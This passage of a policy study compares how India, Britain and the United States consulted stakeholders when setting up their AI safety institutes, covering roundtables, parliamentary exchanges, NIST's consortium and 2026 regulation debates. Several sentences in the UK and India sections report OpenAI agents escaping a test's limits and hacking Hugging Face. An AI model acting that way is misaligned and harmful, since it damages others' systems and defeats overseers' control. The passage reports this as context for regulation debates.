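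It proposed a multi-stakeholder body of officials, companies, experts and representatives of communities that AI was likely to harm. At least 20% of the representatives would come from civil society organisations that had been raising AI safety issues in India. The ministries of labour, health and education would share leadership with the IT ministry, so that the institute would hear about problems in each field.

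The most demanding proposal would require each new AI tool to have its own safety committee, including one external member with a proven record in ethical AI. Nobody could deploy the tool without the committee's clearance. The foundation compared this to the complaints committees that Indian workplaces have for sexual harassment cases, which also include an outsider. The institute would keep a database of suitable external members.

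Clearance of this kind is a veto, which is more power than the British or American institute has over any model. It would also be expensive, since a start-up that released a small update every week might need a committee meeting each time unless the rules exempted minor changes. If the company appointed the other committee members, they could outvote the outsider. The submission does not discuss any of this, perhaps because the foundation was answering a question about developing safety tools, not about regulation.

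### What industry seems to have wanted

Trade associations' views are harder to trace. BSA announced that it had provided guidance on the institute, but its notice does not describe that guidance. A Carnegie Endowment (2024) commentary, published in September before the meeting, gives some idea of the mood. It attributed much of the scepticism about an Indian institute to people who saw the existing institutes as rule-making bodies and feared a further expansion of regulation. That view was mostly mistaken, since neither the British nor the American institute made binding rules, but it gave MeitY a reason to reassure companies early.

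The later roundtable on Mondaq, mentioned above, is documented more fully. Ikigai Law, an Indian law firm that specialises in technology businesses, organised it. According to the firm's *India's AI Safety Institute* (2025), more than 20 people took part, from industry, government, embassies, universities, civil society and think tanks. They met after MeitY had begun its own consultation, and several of their recommendations built on that consultation.

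Participants wanted an advisory body that would develop tests, promote voluntary standards and train people, rather than a regulator like the EU's AI Office. Those who favoured a hub-and-spoke element thought regional centres could respond to local problems and bring in experts on farming or health care. Others discussed a consortium of universities, companies and government bodies, or a more decentralised model.

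The account attributes these views to "participants" without naming them, so readers cannot tell whether the civil society members argued for stronger powers and gave way, or never wanted them. Ikigai Law also advises technology companies, from start-ups to market leaders. A digital rights group might have invited different people and summarised the discussion differently, though that does not make this account inaccurate.

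### What the government announced

The government placed the institute under the IndiaAI Mission's "Safe and Trusted" programme, and the partners would take up the programme's projects. The table compares the main proposals with IndiaAI's announcement.

| Proposal | Who made it | In the January 2025 announcement? |
|---|---|---|
| Hub-and-spoke structure | Several participants at Ikigai Law's roundtable | Yes |
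| No regulatory powers | Consensus at the roundtable | No powers mentioned |
| Research suited to Indian conditions | Digital Empowerment Foundation and the roundtable | Yes |
| Cooperation with foreign institutes | Digital Empowerment Foundation and the roundtable | Not mentioned |
| At least 20% civil society representation | Digital Empowerment Foundation | Not mentioned |
| Grievance redress | Digital Empowerment Foundation | Not mentioned |
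| Clearance committees for new tools | Digital Empowerment Foundation | Not mentioned |

The roundtable's participants got more of what they wanted than the foundation did, but this is weak evidence that they influenced the plan. MeitY had already assumed in its questions that the institute would develop tools for Indian conditions, so it did not need to be persuaded of that. Ikigai Law published its account of the roundtable on 5 February, after the announcement. People from government attended the roundtable and could have passed on its ideas, but no public document shows that they did.

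Another, simpler explanation for the hub-and-spoke model is that it suited a programme India already had. By December 2024 the IndiaAI Mission had chosen eight projects on responsible AI, mostly at universities, on subjects such as reducing bias and making models forget data. It had also opened a second call for proposals. An institute that gave projects to partners could use this programme almost unchanged, whereas a central laboratory like the British one would have needed new staff and probably much more money.

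Two weeks after MeitY's meeting, a manager at The Dialogue, one of the invited think tanks, recommended in Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute* a network of academia, industry, start-ups and civil society. IndiaAI wrote that the institute would work with "all relevant stakeholders", including academia, start-ups, industry and government ministries. It did not list civil society, which the ministry had invited in October and mentioned to Parliament in December.

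The word "including" allows for others, and charities have not been excluded in practice. In May 2025 the institute invited organisations to become partners. IndiaAI listed trusts among the eligible applicants, and many Indian charities are trusts. But applicants needed technical expertise in AI and suitable infrastructure, which a group that mainly hears complaints from the public may not have.

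Each partner sets up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell", and the institute decides what work the cell will do, based partly on what the partner offered in its application. A charity with a cell might test models for bias against women or lower castes if the institute gave it that task, but it would have no vote on whether the institute should study bias at all. The foundation's 20% proposal was about a role in making that kind of decision.

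Civil society groups have also received project funding. Civic Data Labs won one of the first eight projects, a toolkit that lets people take part in auditing algorithms. The second round drew more than 400 proposals, some from civil society groups (Press Information Bureau, 2025). The winners included Digital Futures Lab and Karya, which are working on gender bias in AI for agriculture. These groups' findings may well affect the institute's research, though the groups had little visible effect on the institute's design.

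### Had MeitY already ruled out a regulator?

The best evidence that the ministry had already decided against a regulatory role for the institute comes from the October meeting. Odisha Bytes reports that officials told stakeholders the institute would help set standards, frameworks and guidelines "without acting as a regulatory body or stifling innovation". If that report is accurate, the ministry had taken this position before the meeting. The written questions fit this reading because they did not ask about the institute's powers, as a ministry that was unsure about them probably would have.

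The report is second-hand, though, and officials sometimes describe a preference as if it were a plan. MeitY was also undecided about AI regulation in general. A Carnegie Endowment study published in November 2024 described the government as still building consensus. A subcommittee had drafted a report on AI regulation, not yet public, and the ministry was considering several options, including changes to the Information Technology Act. A stronger institute was therefore conceivable, though nobody in the ministry seems to have been proposing one.

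In December, Derek O'Brien, the opposition member who had criticised the government's record on consulting about bills, asked in Parliament whether the government saw the institute as an adviser and not a regulator, and whether it had settled how to select members. He asked for the details or reasons in each case.

MeitY's reply of 20 December, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), addressed all four parts together and answered none of them directly. Jitin Prasada, the junior minister, described India's place in international AI rankings, the IndiaAI Mission's plans for computing power, its fellowships for students, and the 27 towns and cities that were to get data laboratories. In the last paragraph, the only one about the institute, he said that the government had convened representatives of industry, academia, civil society and international bodies to discuss its "framework,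 scope, and operational model".

In the answer, the minister confirmed that the consultation took place and that the ministry regarded the institute's basic design as the subject of the consultation, but did not mention any of the participants' recommendations. More than ten weeks after the meeting, an elected member who asked about the institute's role learned less from the minister than the invited companies had apparently learned from officials in October.

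The ministry may not have made a final decision, in which case the consultation was more open than the October report suggests, or it may have decided and seen no benefit in telling an opposition member. The second explanation seems more likely, at least on the question of regulation, because the mandate that the institute later published matches what officials reportedly described in October. It covers research, India-specific guidelines, training and preparing for future AI systems, and includes no power over companies.

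The consultation probably changed nothing on that question, although companies may have influenced the plan earlier, if only because officials expected them to object. The consultation could more easily have affected the institute's structure, partners and research topics, on which the ministry seems to have had no firm public position.

### Consultation on AI policy more widely

MeitY continued to consult after the October meeting, but mostly on AI policy in general. In November 2024 it began a series of five meetings with UNESCO. The meetings were part of UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, which examines how prepared a country is to develop and use AI ethically, and were meant to produce a policy report on India. Ikigai Law, the firm that held the roundtable on the institute, was the implementing partner. Rediff's *UNESCO 'IT Ministry Discuss AI Safety 'Ethics in India* (2024) covers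 the first meeting.

The series ran until June 2025, so at least the last meeting came too late to affect the founding. The earlier ones could have affected it, but they were meant to identify India's strengths and gaps across AI policy, and no one seems to have traced a feature of the institute to them. They are better evidence of how the ministry saw the subject. *UNESCO and MeitY organise national stakeholder workshop on ethics of AI* describes a separate workshop with UNESCO, where Singh said that when people used the word "ethics", the ministry preferred to talk of "safe and trusted AI" that would not harm users. He wanted a framework that promoted innovation and limited the risks.

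The subcommittee's draft appeared in January 2025 as a report on developing AI governance guidelines, and this time anyone could comment. The original deadline was 27 January, according to Cyber Secure India's *India's comprehensive plan AI development and governance*. That gave people less than the 30 days that the Pre-Legislative Consultation Policy sets for draft laws. The policy did not apply to the report, which was not a draft law, but critics still objected to the short deadline and to MeitY publishing the report only in English. MeitY later allowed another month.

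Access Now's *Feedback on the “AI Governance Guidelines Development Report”* (2025) shows what a group from the October meeting wanted once it had a text to work on. It supported the draft's principles but asked for several changes:

- Government bodies should have to disclose how they use AI, whereas the draft relied on voluntary commitments.
- Encrypted messaging services should not have to make messages traceable, because that would force them to weaken their encryption.
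- Industry groups should consult others before they write their own voluntary commitments.
- A proposed committee of ministries should take advice from academics, civil society and other experts, as well as from government and industry.

These requests are much more specific than most of what survives from the consultation on the institute. That is probably due more to the document, which gave respondents particular recommendations to object to, than to the group.

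The government published the final India AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. They recommend an AI Governance Group to coordinate policy across government, a Technology and Policy Expert Committee to advise it, and a well-resourced AI Safety Institute to supply technical expertise. The expert committee partly meets Access Now's request for outside advice, but government-appointed experts may not represent civil society. The guidelines also keep the institute in an advisory role.

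The government told Parliament that it had received over 100 suggestions on the draft, while the final guidelines refer to more than 2,500 submissions. Both figures could be correct if the lower one is an early count, or if officials merged similar comments and counted distinct ideas. But one submission can contain many suggestions, which would widen the gap. Without the submissions themselves, it is safest to assume that "over 100" is not the number of people who took part.

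### How far the institute operates

Government sources differ on whether the institute exists yet. IndiaAI wrote in January 2025 that the institute "will be set up". The call for partners, open from May to July 2025 after a month's extension, described it as already established. In March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) reported that the institute was working to build safety and trust in AI, with stakeholders connected through the hub-and-spoke model.

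Seven months later, Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, spoke of the institute as not yet formally constituted. Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reports that the mission had 13 projects under the Safe and Trusted programme and intended to add more once the institute was set up formally. A week earlier, the Hindustan Times had published an opinion article titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), which suggests that India did not yet clearly have one.

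These statements are consistent if the institute is so far mainly a programme. It has a name, a mandate, a call for partners and funded research, but is apparently not yet a formal organisation with its own members. Eight of the 13 projects predate the announcement, and the mission would probably have funded some of the others anyway.

Its output also looks modest. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur who works on AI, complained at the same event that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark till date", although developing benchmarks is part of the institute's mandate. His university has one of the eight original projects, so he is probably well informed, but he may also have an interest in more funding.

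O'Brien's question about how the institute will select its members still has no public answer. If the government has not settled it, the delay gives MeitY another chance to consult on it, including with people who felt ignored in 2024. The institute's formal constitution would be a natural point to decide whether civil society gets seats, how many, and what powers their holders would have.

### The promised paper on regulation

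By autumn 2026 the government had become more willing to regulate. Shrivastava saw a dire need for proper regulation, citing Anthropic's restricted model Mythos and an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He also wanted India and other countries to take part in consultations on international AI safety rules, so that China and the United States would not settle them alone.

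The next day, 8 October, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) quotes him calling safety "the most important point". He was particularly concerned about deepfakes, and wanted a "techno-legal solution" that combined technical tools with legislation. He said stakeholders would have to be brought on board, but that industry would have to take the main responsibility for dealing with the risks.

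On 23 October he went further and said that AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). Months earlier, the government had held that India did not yet need a law covering AI across all sectors. The new consultation was to take views from citizens as well as industry, which would make it wider than the invitation-only meeting of 2024.

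The consultation paper was still unpublished on 6 December, four weeks after it was due, when Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry blamed the delay on developments in advanced AI models. This is a fair reason to revise a paper on safety, given how much the models had changed that autumn, but it could also justify waiting indefinitely because the models are unlikely to stop changing.

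If the paper leads to a bill, Parliament will have to consider who should enforce the law. That would reopen the question of whether the institute should have any power over the companies whose models it studies, which MeitY left out of its list in October 2024.

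## United Kingdom: an institute founded between a consultation and the government's reply

In 2023, before it founded its institute, the UK government also held an open consultation, but this one was about how Britain should regulate AI. The government launched the institute 19 weeks after the consultation closed and almost 14 weeks before it replied to respondents, so the reply presented the institute as already existing.

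| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 March 2023 | The government publishes a white paper (a statement of policy plans) on AI regulation and asks for views |
| 24 April 2023 | It announces £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT |
| 18 June 2023 | It names Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as the taskforce's chair |
| 21 June 2023 | The consultation closes |
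| 26 October 2023 | The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, says in a speech that Britain will set up an AI safety institute |
| 2 November 2023 | The government launches the institute at the AI Safety Summit and makes the taskforce permanent under the new name |
| 6 February 2024 | The government replies to the consultation |

### What the white paper asked

The white paper proposed relying on existing regulators, such as those for data protection and competition, rather than creating a new one. They would apply five shared principles in their own fields, and a new central function within government would coordinate them and watch for gaps.

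The UK government's *AI regulation* (2023) lists the topics on which it wanted feedback:

1. the shared principles
2. a legal duty on regulators to have regard to them
3. the new central functions
4. education for consumers, businesses and regulators
5. who should be legally responsible when AI causes harm
6. how to regulate foundation models
7. a "sandbox" in which companies could try out products under a regulator's supervision

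None of these was a state body to test AI models, though the third and sixth came closest. The central function was meant to oversee the regulatory framework, which is work for policy staff, whereas the institute employs scientists to examine models. The government did ask whether other approaches to foundation models would work better, so a respondent could have suggested a public testing laboratory. But nobody could comment on the institute's remit, host or powers, because there was no plan for it yet.

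Meanwhile, ministers were making decisions about foundation models outside the consultation. They funded the taskforce less than four weeks after the consultation opened. On 24 May Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and in June he announced that the three companies would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. The institute later depended on such arrangements. A charity drafting its consultation response that month had no part in them and probably did not know they mattered.

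This doesn't make the consultation a sham, because the white paper was mostly about questions such as who should regulate a bank's lending software, and a research taskforce settles very little about those. The Gunning principles would hardly have helped a respondent who felt bypassed, since the government never put the institute forward as a proposal.

### Who responded

The government received 409 written responses. It also "proactively engaged" with 364 individuals through roundtables, technical workshops, one-to-one meetings and its regular contact with regulators. The official wording could include online meetings, although some accounts describe these 364 as people met in person.

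Other secondary accounts give a total of "over 545 individuals and organisations". The two official figures add up to 773, so the lower total may leave out people who both wrote in and attended a meeting, or count several people from one organisation once. Citing the two official figures separately is safer than citing either total.

Respondents included small and large businesses, universities, think tanks, charities, regulators, law firms, public bodies and members of the public. The official summary puts "trade unions or associations" in the same category as industry and large businesses, so readers cannot tell from it how many unions replied.

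Officials sought out people they seldom heard from. They held roundtables on marginalised communities, public trust and citizens' perspectives, and others for smaller businesses and open-source developers. That is more than the American or Colombian governments did in the consultations that Aaronson and Moreno compared. But officials missed a chance to consult some of the right people about the institute, because they asked them only about other things.

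### What respondents wanted and what the reply adopted

In its reply, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported "strong support from stakeholders across society" for the framework. It said it had set up the central function in response to feedback, to make regulation more coherent. A new team would assess and monitor risks that cut across sectors.

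Some groups wanted more than coordination. The July 2023 proposals from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, included formal channels for civil society groups to feed into regulation and an AI ombudsman to help people get redress. The government's reply announced a steering committee of government and regulator representatives. It also promised to include civil society in targeted consultations on the risk register and on how to evaluate the framework, but these would be occasional rather than a permanent channel.

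| Matter | White paper, March 2023 | Reply, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Central function | Proposed | Set up, with feedback given as a reason |
| Regulators' skills | Raised as a question | £10 million to improve them |
| Binding rules for developers of the most capable models | Open question about foundation models | A case for such rules "in the future", with no date |
| AI safety institute | Not among the topics | Already created |

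The government had proposed the central function itself, so the function's creation is weak evidence that respondents had influence. More interestingly, the government shifted its position on binding rules. In its reply, it accepted that every country would eventually need some mandatory measures, and made a case for targeted requirements on the few organisations that develop the most capable systems. Respondents may have contributed to this shift, but so may the summit, the companies' own warnings and nearly a year of rapid progress in AI.

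The foreword also suggests whose approval ministers valued. It names Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic as supporters of the British approach, but none of the "many leading voices in academia and civil society" who the minister says also supported it.

### The summit and the people outside it

Sunak announced the institute a week before the AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Summit participants therefore could not influence the decision to create it, though they could still affect whether it would have anything to test.

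The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology described the summit as bringing industry, academia and civil society together with 28 countries and the EU. The published list of attendees had more than 40 universities, research bodies and civil society groups, and about 40 companies and industry bodies. It included critics of the AI industry, such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, but no trade union.

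The second day of the summit was smaller, with mostly governments and leading companies attending. Developers agreed that day to let governments test their most powerful models, so the fewest outsiders were present for the part of the summit that mattered most to the institute.

On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak. The Trades Union Congress, the campaign group Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group coordinated it, and signatories included Amnesty International and union federations from Europe and the United States. They called the summit a "missed opportunity" and objected that it was closed, concentrated on remote risks from advanced systems, and marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI.

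Civil society groups were on the attendance list, so the letter is wrong if it means that the government excluded them altogether. The narrower complaint is much stronger, because most of the non-commercial participants were experts on AI, and few could claim to speak for people who had lost a job or a benefit payment because of an automated decision. The government's preparatory discussions had the same gap, since they were with three learned or research bodies (the Royal Society, the British Academy and the Alan Turing Institute) and a trade association, techUK.

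Connected by Data also tried to show what public participation could look like. Its People's Panel on AI had 11 members of the public, chosen by lot to give a mix of backgrounds. Over four days they attended the AI Fringe, a series of public talks held in London alongside the summit. They questioned speakers and discussed what they had heard with the help of facilitators. Their joint recommendations included a system of AI governance that put citizens at the centre of decisions and support for workers whose jobs AI would change.

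The panel's eleven members were too few to represent a country of nearly 70 million, and the programme of talks shaped what they learned about. But the panel showed that ordinary people could follow the subject and agree on requests within a week, which is evidence against the view that AI safety is too technical for them. The government had not commissioned the panel and did not have to reply to it, and nothing in the institute's design appears to come from the panel.

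### A promised law and a change of name

The Labour Party won the July 2024 election after promising binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The new government repeated the aim in the King's Speech that month. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that legislation would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into a separate body, more independent of ministers.

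Ministers also said they would consult on their proposals first. This would have been the general public's first chance to comment formally on the institute's powers and its relationship to government. The bill was repeatedly delayed during 2025, and the consultation does not appear to have opened.

The government did change the institute's name and priorities in that time. On 14 February 2025 Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would focus on risks such as cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. The same day the government announced a cooperation agreement with Anthropic.

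There is no sign of a public consultation on the change. The Ada Lovelace Institute could only object after the announcement, when it said the government had cut bias out of the remit. In its 2024 reply, the government had defined safety and security together as the "protection, wellbeing, and autonomy of civil society and the population". It said that safety often meant preventing harms from AI, while AI security meant protecting AI systems from interference. By those definitions, the new name hardly describes the institute's work. It makes more sense as a statement about national security, and a consultation might have forced ministers to explain what they meant by it.

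Even if Britain had consulted on the original institute in 2023 and respondents had secured a promise that it would study bias, a minister could have dropped that promise in a speech 15 months later.

### How voluntary access has worked

The companies' promises at the summit soon proved unreliable. By May 2024 the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, although this was supposed to be a central part of its work. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the next government to name any developers that had refused. Naming them would have been a mild penalty, but the government had no legal powers and almost no other penalty available.

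The institute has since tested many leading models, so voluntary access often works. Its weakness is that others control it, as the 17-day interruption in autumn 2026 showed. On 12 October the institute was again evaluating the latest generation of models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). That wording implies that Britain has to negotiate access.

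### The debate over legal powers in 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and quickly broke up the technology department. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) described responsibility for technology as scattered across government. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported that ministers admitted in September parts of the old department still had not been reassigned. The consultation on the AI bill had not yet taken place, and it was now unclear which minister was responsible for it.

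Pressure for a law grew at the same time. In July several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the attack. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), published by the House of Commons, also raised the case of Matt Clifford, who had helped to organise the 2023 summit as Sunak's representative. He had accepted a global lobbying role with Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it related to AI. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. The case shows that British governments take advice on AI from a small circle of people, though it does not show that Clifford favoured any company in 2023.

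In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights was instead most concerned about discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy. It found that no single body coordinated the regulation of AI, although the government had set up a central function for roughly that purpose after the 2023 consultation. The government had two months to respond, but had not done so three days after the November deadline.

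More than 70 MPs and peers went further and asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The government thought this was the wrong approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), was less definite about regulation in general, telling another committee chair on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

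#### The October measures

On 12 October the government announced that it would use advanced AI to find weaknesses in its own computer systems, prepare for major incidents involving AI agents, and consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services such as hospitals. It would also look at how organisations could report serious incidents and near misses.

In a statement to Parliament the same day, Narayan (2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*) wrote that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own technology. This is a good argument for having an institute and also for not leaving its access to the companies' discretion, but the statement's main measures did not remove that discretion.

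Within days, though, the government proposed the clause on inspecting and testing AI companies. According to Smith, it would give the government very broad discretion and apply to companies anywhere in the world. Ministers tabled it quietly, without a public consultation on the text. Parliament can still debate and amend it, but outside groups have much less time to respond to a new clause in a bill already under way than they would to a white paper.

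The Cabinet Office said that parliamentarians, technical experts and "the operators who would need to deliver them" would help work out the detail of the October measures. This list leaves out charities, unions and the public, unless a member of parliament takes up their case.

#### What the Commons committee heard and recommended

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its inquiry on 13 October, the day after the announcement. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee's account, describes three panels. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic first said that they had left over safety concerns. The committee then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally heard from the institute and senior officials.

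This order of witnesses was clever because it made the companies respond in public, minutes after the allegations. In a written consultation, a company and its critics each send officials a document and never have to answer one another. The range of witnesses was still narrow, since all of them worked, or had worked, for an AI developer or the government. Others could submit written evidence to the committee.

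The committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November, five weeks after the first session. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's work as "invaluable" but identified three things that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee:

- access to new models before their release
- disclosure of incidents
- action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe

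The third is the most important, and a right of access alone would not fix it, because an institute that finds a model dangerous would still have to persuade the developer not to release it. The committee therefore treated the lack of power to restrict or halt deployment as a separate gap. Its other concerns included independent checks on companies' safety claims, controls on models that developers use internally, mandatory incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

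It made recommendations on every gap, including statutory access, and suggested that Britain might need five approaches together: targeted legislation, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. It argued that government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. On that view, experts, companies and the institute inform the decision.

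The recommendations are a dated text that anyone can compare with the government's next move. Neither the institute's founding in 2023 nor its change of name in 2025 provided such a text.

#### The directors' letter and the government's answer

On 29 November the institute's directors wrote to Burnham. He read two passages of the letter to the Commons Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of other committees. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They believed, though they were highly uncertain, that "capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They did not ask for legal powers in either passage.

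The government published de Zoete and Burnikell's letter the next day. The letter was advice from inside the state rather than consultation, but it probably had more effect than any outside submission. Burnham said his statement had come from the institute, from conversations with other leaders, and from his own conversations with AI companies, including Anthropic, some of which had told him that intervention was needed. He did not mention charities, unions or the public as influences.

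He proposed four principles: human control of AI, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification of developers' safety work, and the use of AI for good. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that they echoed many of the committee's recommendations. The committee's report, published 12 days earlier, may well have influenced the principles, but the companies and the institute had also been talking to the government, and several of the ideas were already common in AI policy.

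The principles were also mainly a starting point for international talks. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office presented them as something for nations to rally behind, and Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027.

A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued against a purely British law. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports his concern that such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models. The danger is real, because most leading developers are American or Chinese and could release their products elsewhere first. But that autumn's interruption happened without such a law, so voluntary cooperation carries some of the same risk. Companies that want to sell in Britain would also have reasons to stay.

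Reynolds's position is compatible with the October clause if ministers want a reserve power to inspect companies but not a general AI law. If so, the government has been narrowing its plans since 2024 without holding the consultation that was supposed to come first.

### What a consultation could still decide

A consultation held now would come too late to decide whether Britain has an institute or what its main subject is. If Parliament passes the October clause, the principle of inspection will be settled too. Respondents could still influence how the power works:

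- **Who is covered.** A duty might apply only to a few developers of the most capable models, or also to companies that adapt them.
- **When testing happens.** Testing just before release would miss models that a developer already uses internally, including to build other models.
- **Who holds the power.** If the institute could compel access itself, it would become more like a regulator, and companies might stop speaking to it freely. A separate regulator could make the demand and ask the institute to run the tests.
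- **What follows a bad result.** Ministers could have power to delay a release, or the institute could only publish its concerns.
- **What the public learns.** Developers will want to protect trade secrets, and officials will want to keep dangerous findings from criminals. Charities and journalists will want enough detail to judge whether testing works.

The third choice is the most difficult for the institute. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grew. Its staff have spent three years building trust with developers and have an interest in keeping it, which is a reason to hear from people who don't depend on that trust.

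A wider consultation could also reopen debate about the institute's remit. The human rights committee's concerns about discrimination and privacy fall largely outside the institute's work since 2025, and would probably stay outside it under a bill limited to cybersecurity. The business committee has issued its own call for evidence, on Britain's role in securing a global convention on AI safety in 2027. Anyone may respond, but the committee can only pass on what it hears to the ministers who will negotiate.

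## United States: outside organisations invited in as members after the founding

The United States asked outside organisations to help with its institute's work only after announcing the institute. On 2 November 2023, one day after the announcement at Britain's AI Safety Summit, NIST (2023) published a call for members of a consortium that it described as "a core element" of the institute.

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October, gave NIST several of the jobs the consortium would help with, such as writing guidance on generative AI, finding ways to authenticate digital content, and creating benchmarks and test environments. By the time anyone could apply to join the consortium, the government had decided to create the institute, placed it in NIST and set much of its early work. Members could still affect how the institute measured AI and what went into its guidelines.

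| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | The government announces the US AI Safety Institute |
| 2 November 2023 | NIST calls for consortium members |
| 8 February 2024 | The consortium has more than 200 members |
| June 2025 | The institute becomes CAISI, without "safety" in its name |
| July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan |
| 29 May 2026 | NIST renames the consortium and gives it six task groups |
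| 29 September 2026 | Six AI companies sign a safety accord at the White House |
| 20 October 2026 | NIST's updated call for members now refers to "super intelligence" |

### How an organisation joins

The official notice, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), describes a procedure that has changed little since:

1. An organisation sends a letter of interest. It explains what role it would play, what expertise it has, and which products, data or services it would use.
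2. NIST checks that the letter is complete and relevant, and selects participants on a first come, first served basis.
3. The organisation signs a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA.
4. Its staff work with NIST and the other members.

A CRADA is a contract under which a federal laboratory and outside partners do research together. The law NIST cited for it lets the laboratory contribute staff, equipment and facilities but not money, so members pay for their own work. Organisations that cannot legally sign a CRADA may join under a separate agreement if NIST allows it.

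The notice listed the kinds of contribution sought from members: knowledge of at least one of 17 fields, from measurement and system design to fairness and economics; models, data or products; infrastructure; and space to host researchers and workshops. A large developer could offer all of these, while a university department could perhaps offer two.

The notice also listed nine areas of work, including benchmarks for harmful capabilities, methods for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), guidance on workforce skills, and research on how people make sense of AI. NIST had therefore outlined the programme before the first member joined.

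| Matter | What members do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Apply | NIST |
| Areas of work | Contribute where they have expertise | NIST |
| Use of a member's data, model or text | Offer it | NIST, which does not guarantee to use it |
| NIST guidelines | Supply knowledge and help develop drafts | NIST |
| Industry standards | Help write early drafts | Standards bodies led by the private sector |
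| A change in the consortium's purpose | Sign an amendment | NIST, following government priorities |

The notice doesn't give members a vote. The agreement might contain more rights, but NIST offers its template only to qualifying applicants, so an organisation apparently has to apply before it can read the terms. Judging by the public documents, members are consulted and also do unpaid work. In return they get regular contact with NIST's staff and with one another, which sending in a comment doesn't provide.

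### Who joined

NIST extended its deadline for letters from 2 December 2023 to 15 January 2024. More than 600 arrived in the 75-day window, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*. The consortium had more than 200 members at its launch in February and eventually more than 280, so a little under half the applicants seem to have got in. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) said NIST would tell applicants whether it had selected or declined them, but gave no figures for either. Some applicants may also have withdrawn after seeing the agreement.

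NIST's overview of the consortium does not break down membership by sector. NIST's *AISIC Member Perspectives*, which collects statements from current and provisional members, shows the range of sectors. The table gives examples, but the number of names in a row does not reflect the size of that group.

| Kind of member | Examples |
|---|---|
| Technology companies | Adobe, Amazon, AMD, Cisco |
| Companies in other industries | BP, Backpack Healthcare |
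| Firms that audit AI systems or help companies govern them | BABL AI, Credo AI |
| Trade associations | BSA, Alliance for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare |
| Universities | Carnegie Mellon, Cornell, the University at Albany |
| AI safety research groups | METR, Apollo Research, the Center for AI Safety |
| Charities and think tanks | Benefits Data Trust, the Center for a New American Security |
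| State government | California Department of Technology |

MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, reported that Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were also members. In India, the press named a dozen organisations as MeitY's invitees, including these three and BSA. Most charities would find it hard to keep up with even one country's process, while a company with a worldwide policy team can take part in all of them.

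This membership is wider than the invitation list in New Delhi or the witness list at the Commons committee's first session. It brought together people who build AI, people who test it, and hospitals and state agencies that use it. Most of the members' launch statements were celebratory, and few members mentioned anything they wanted NIST to do differently.

Some do reveal an interest. Adobe looked forward to the work on authenticating digital content, and hoped to share lessons from its own initiative and to advance C2PA, an open technical standard it supports. The company knows the subject well, which is a good reason to include it, but it would also gain if NIST's guidance favoured the standard. The executive order and the notice had already included the topic, however, so Adobe's membership did not put it on the agenda.

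### What technical selection does to small groups

When the consortium was announced, NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, promised "close collaboration among government agencies, companies and impacted communities". But in the notice, NIST asked for responses from a narrower group, "all sources of relevant technical capabilities", so being affected by AI did not qualify anyone for membership.

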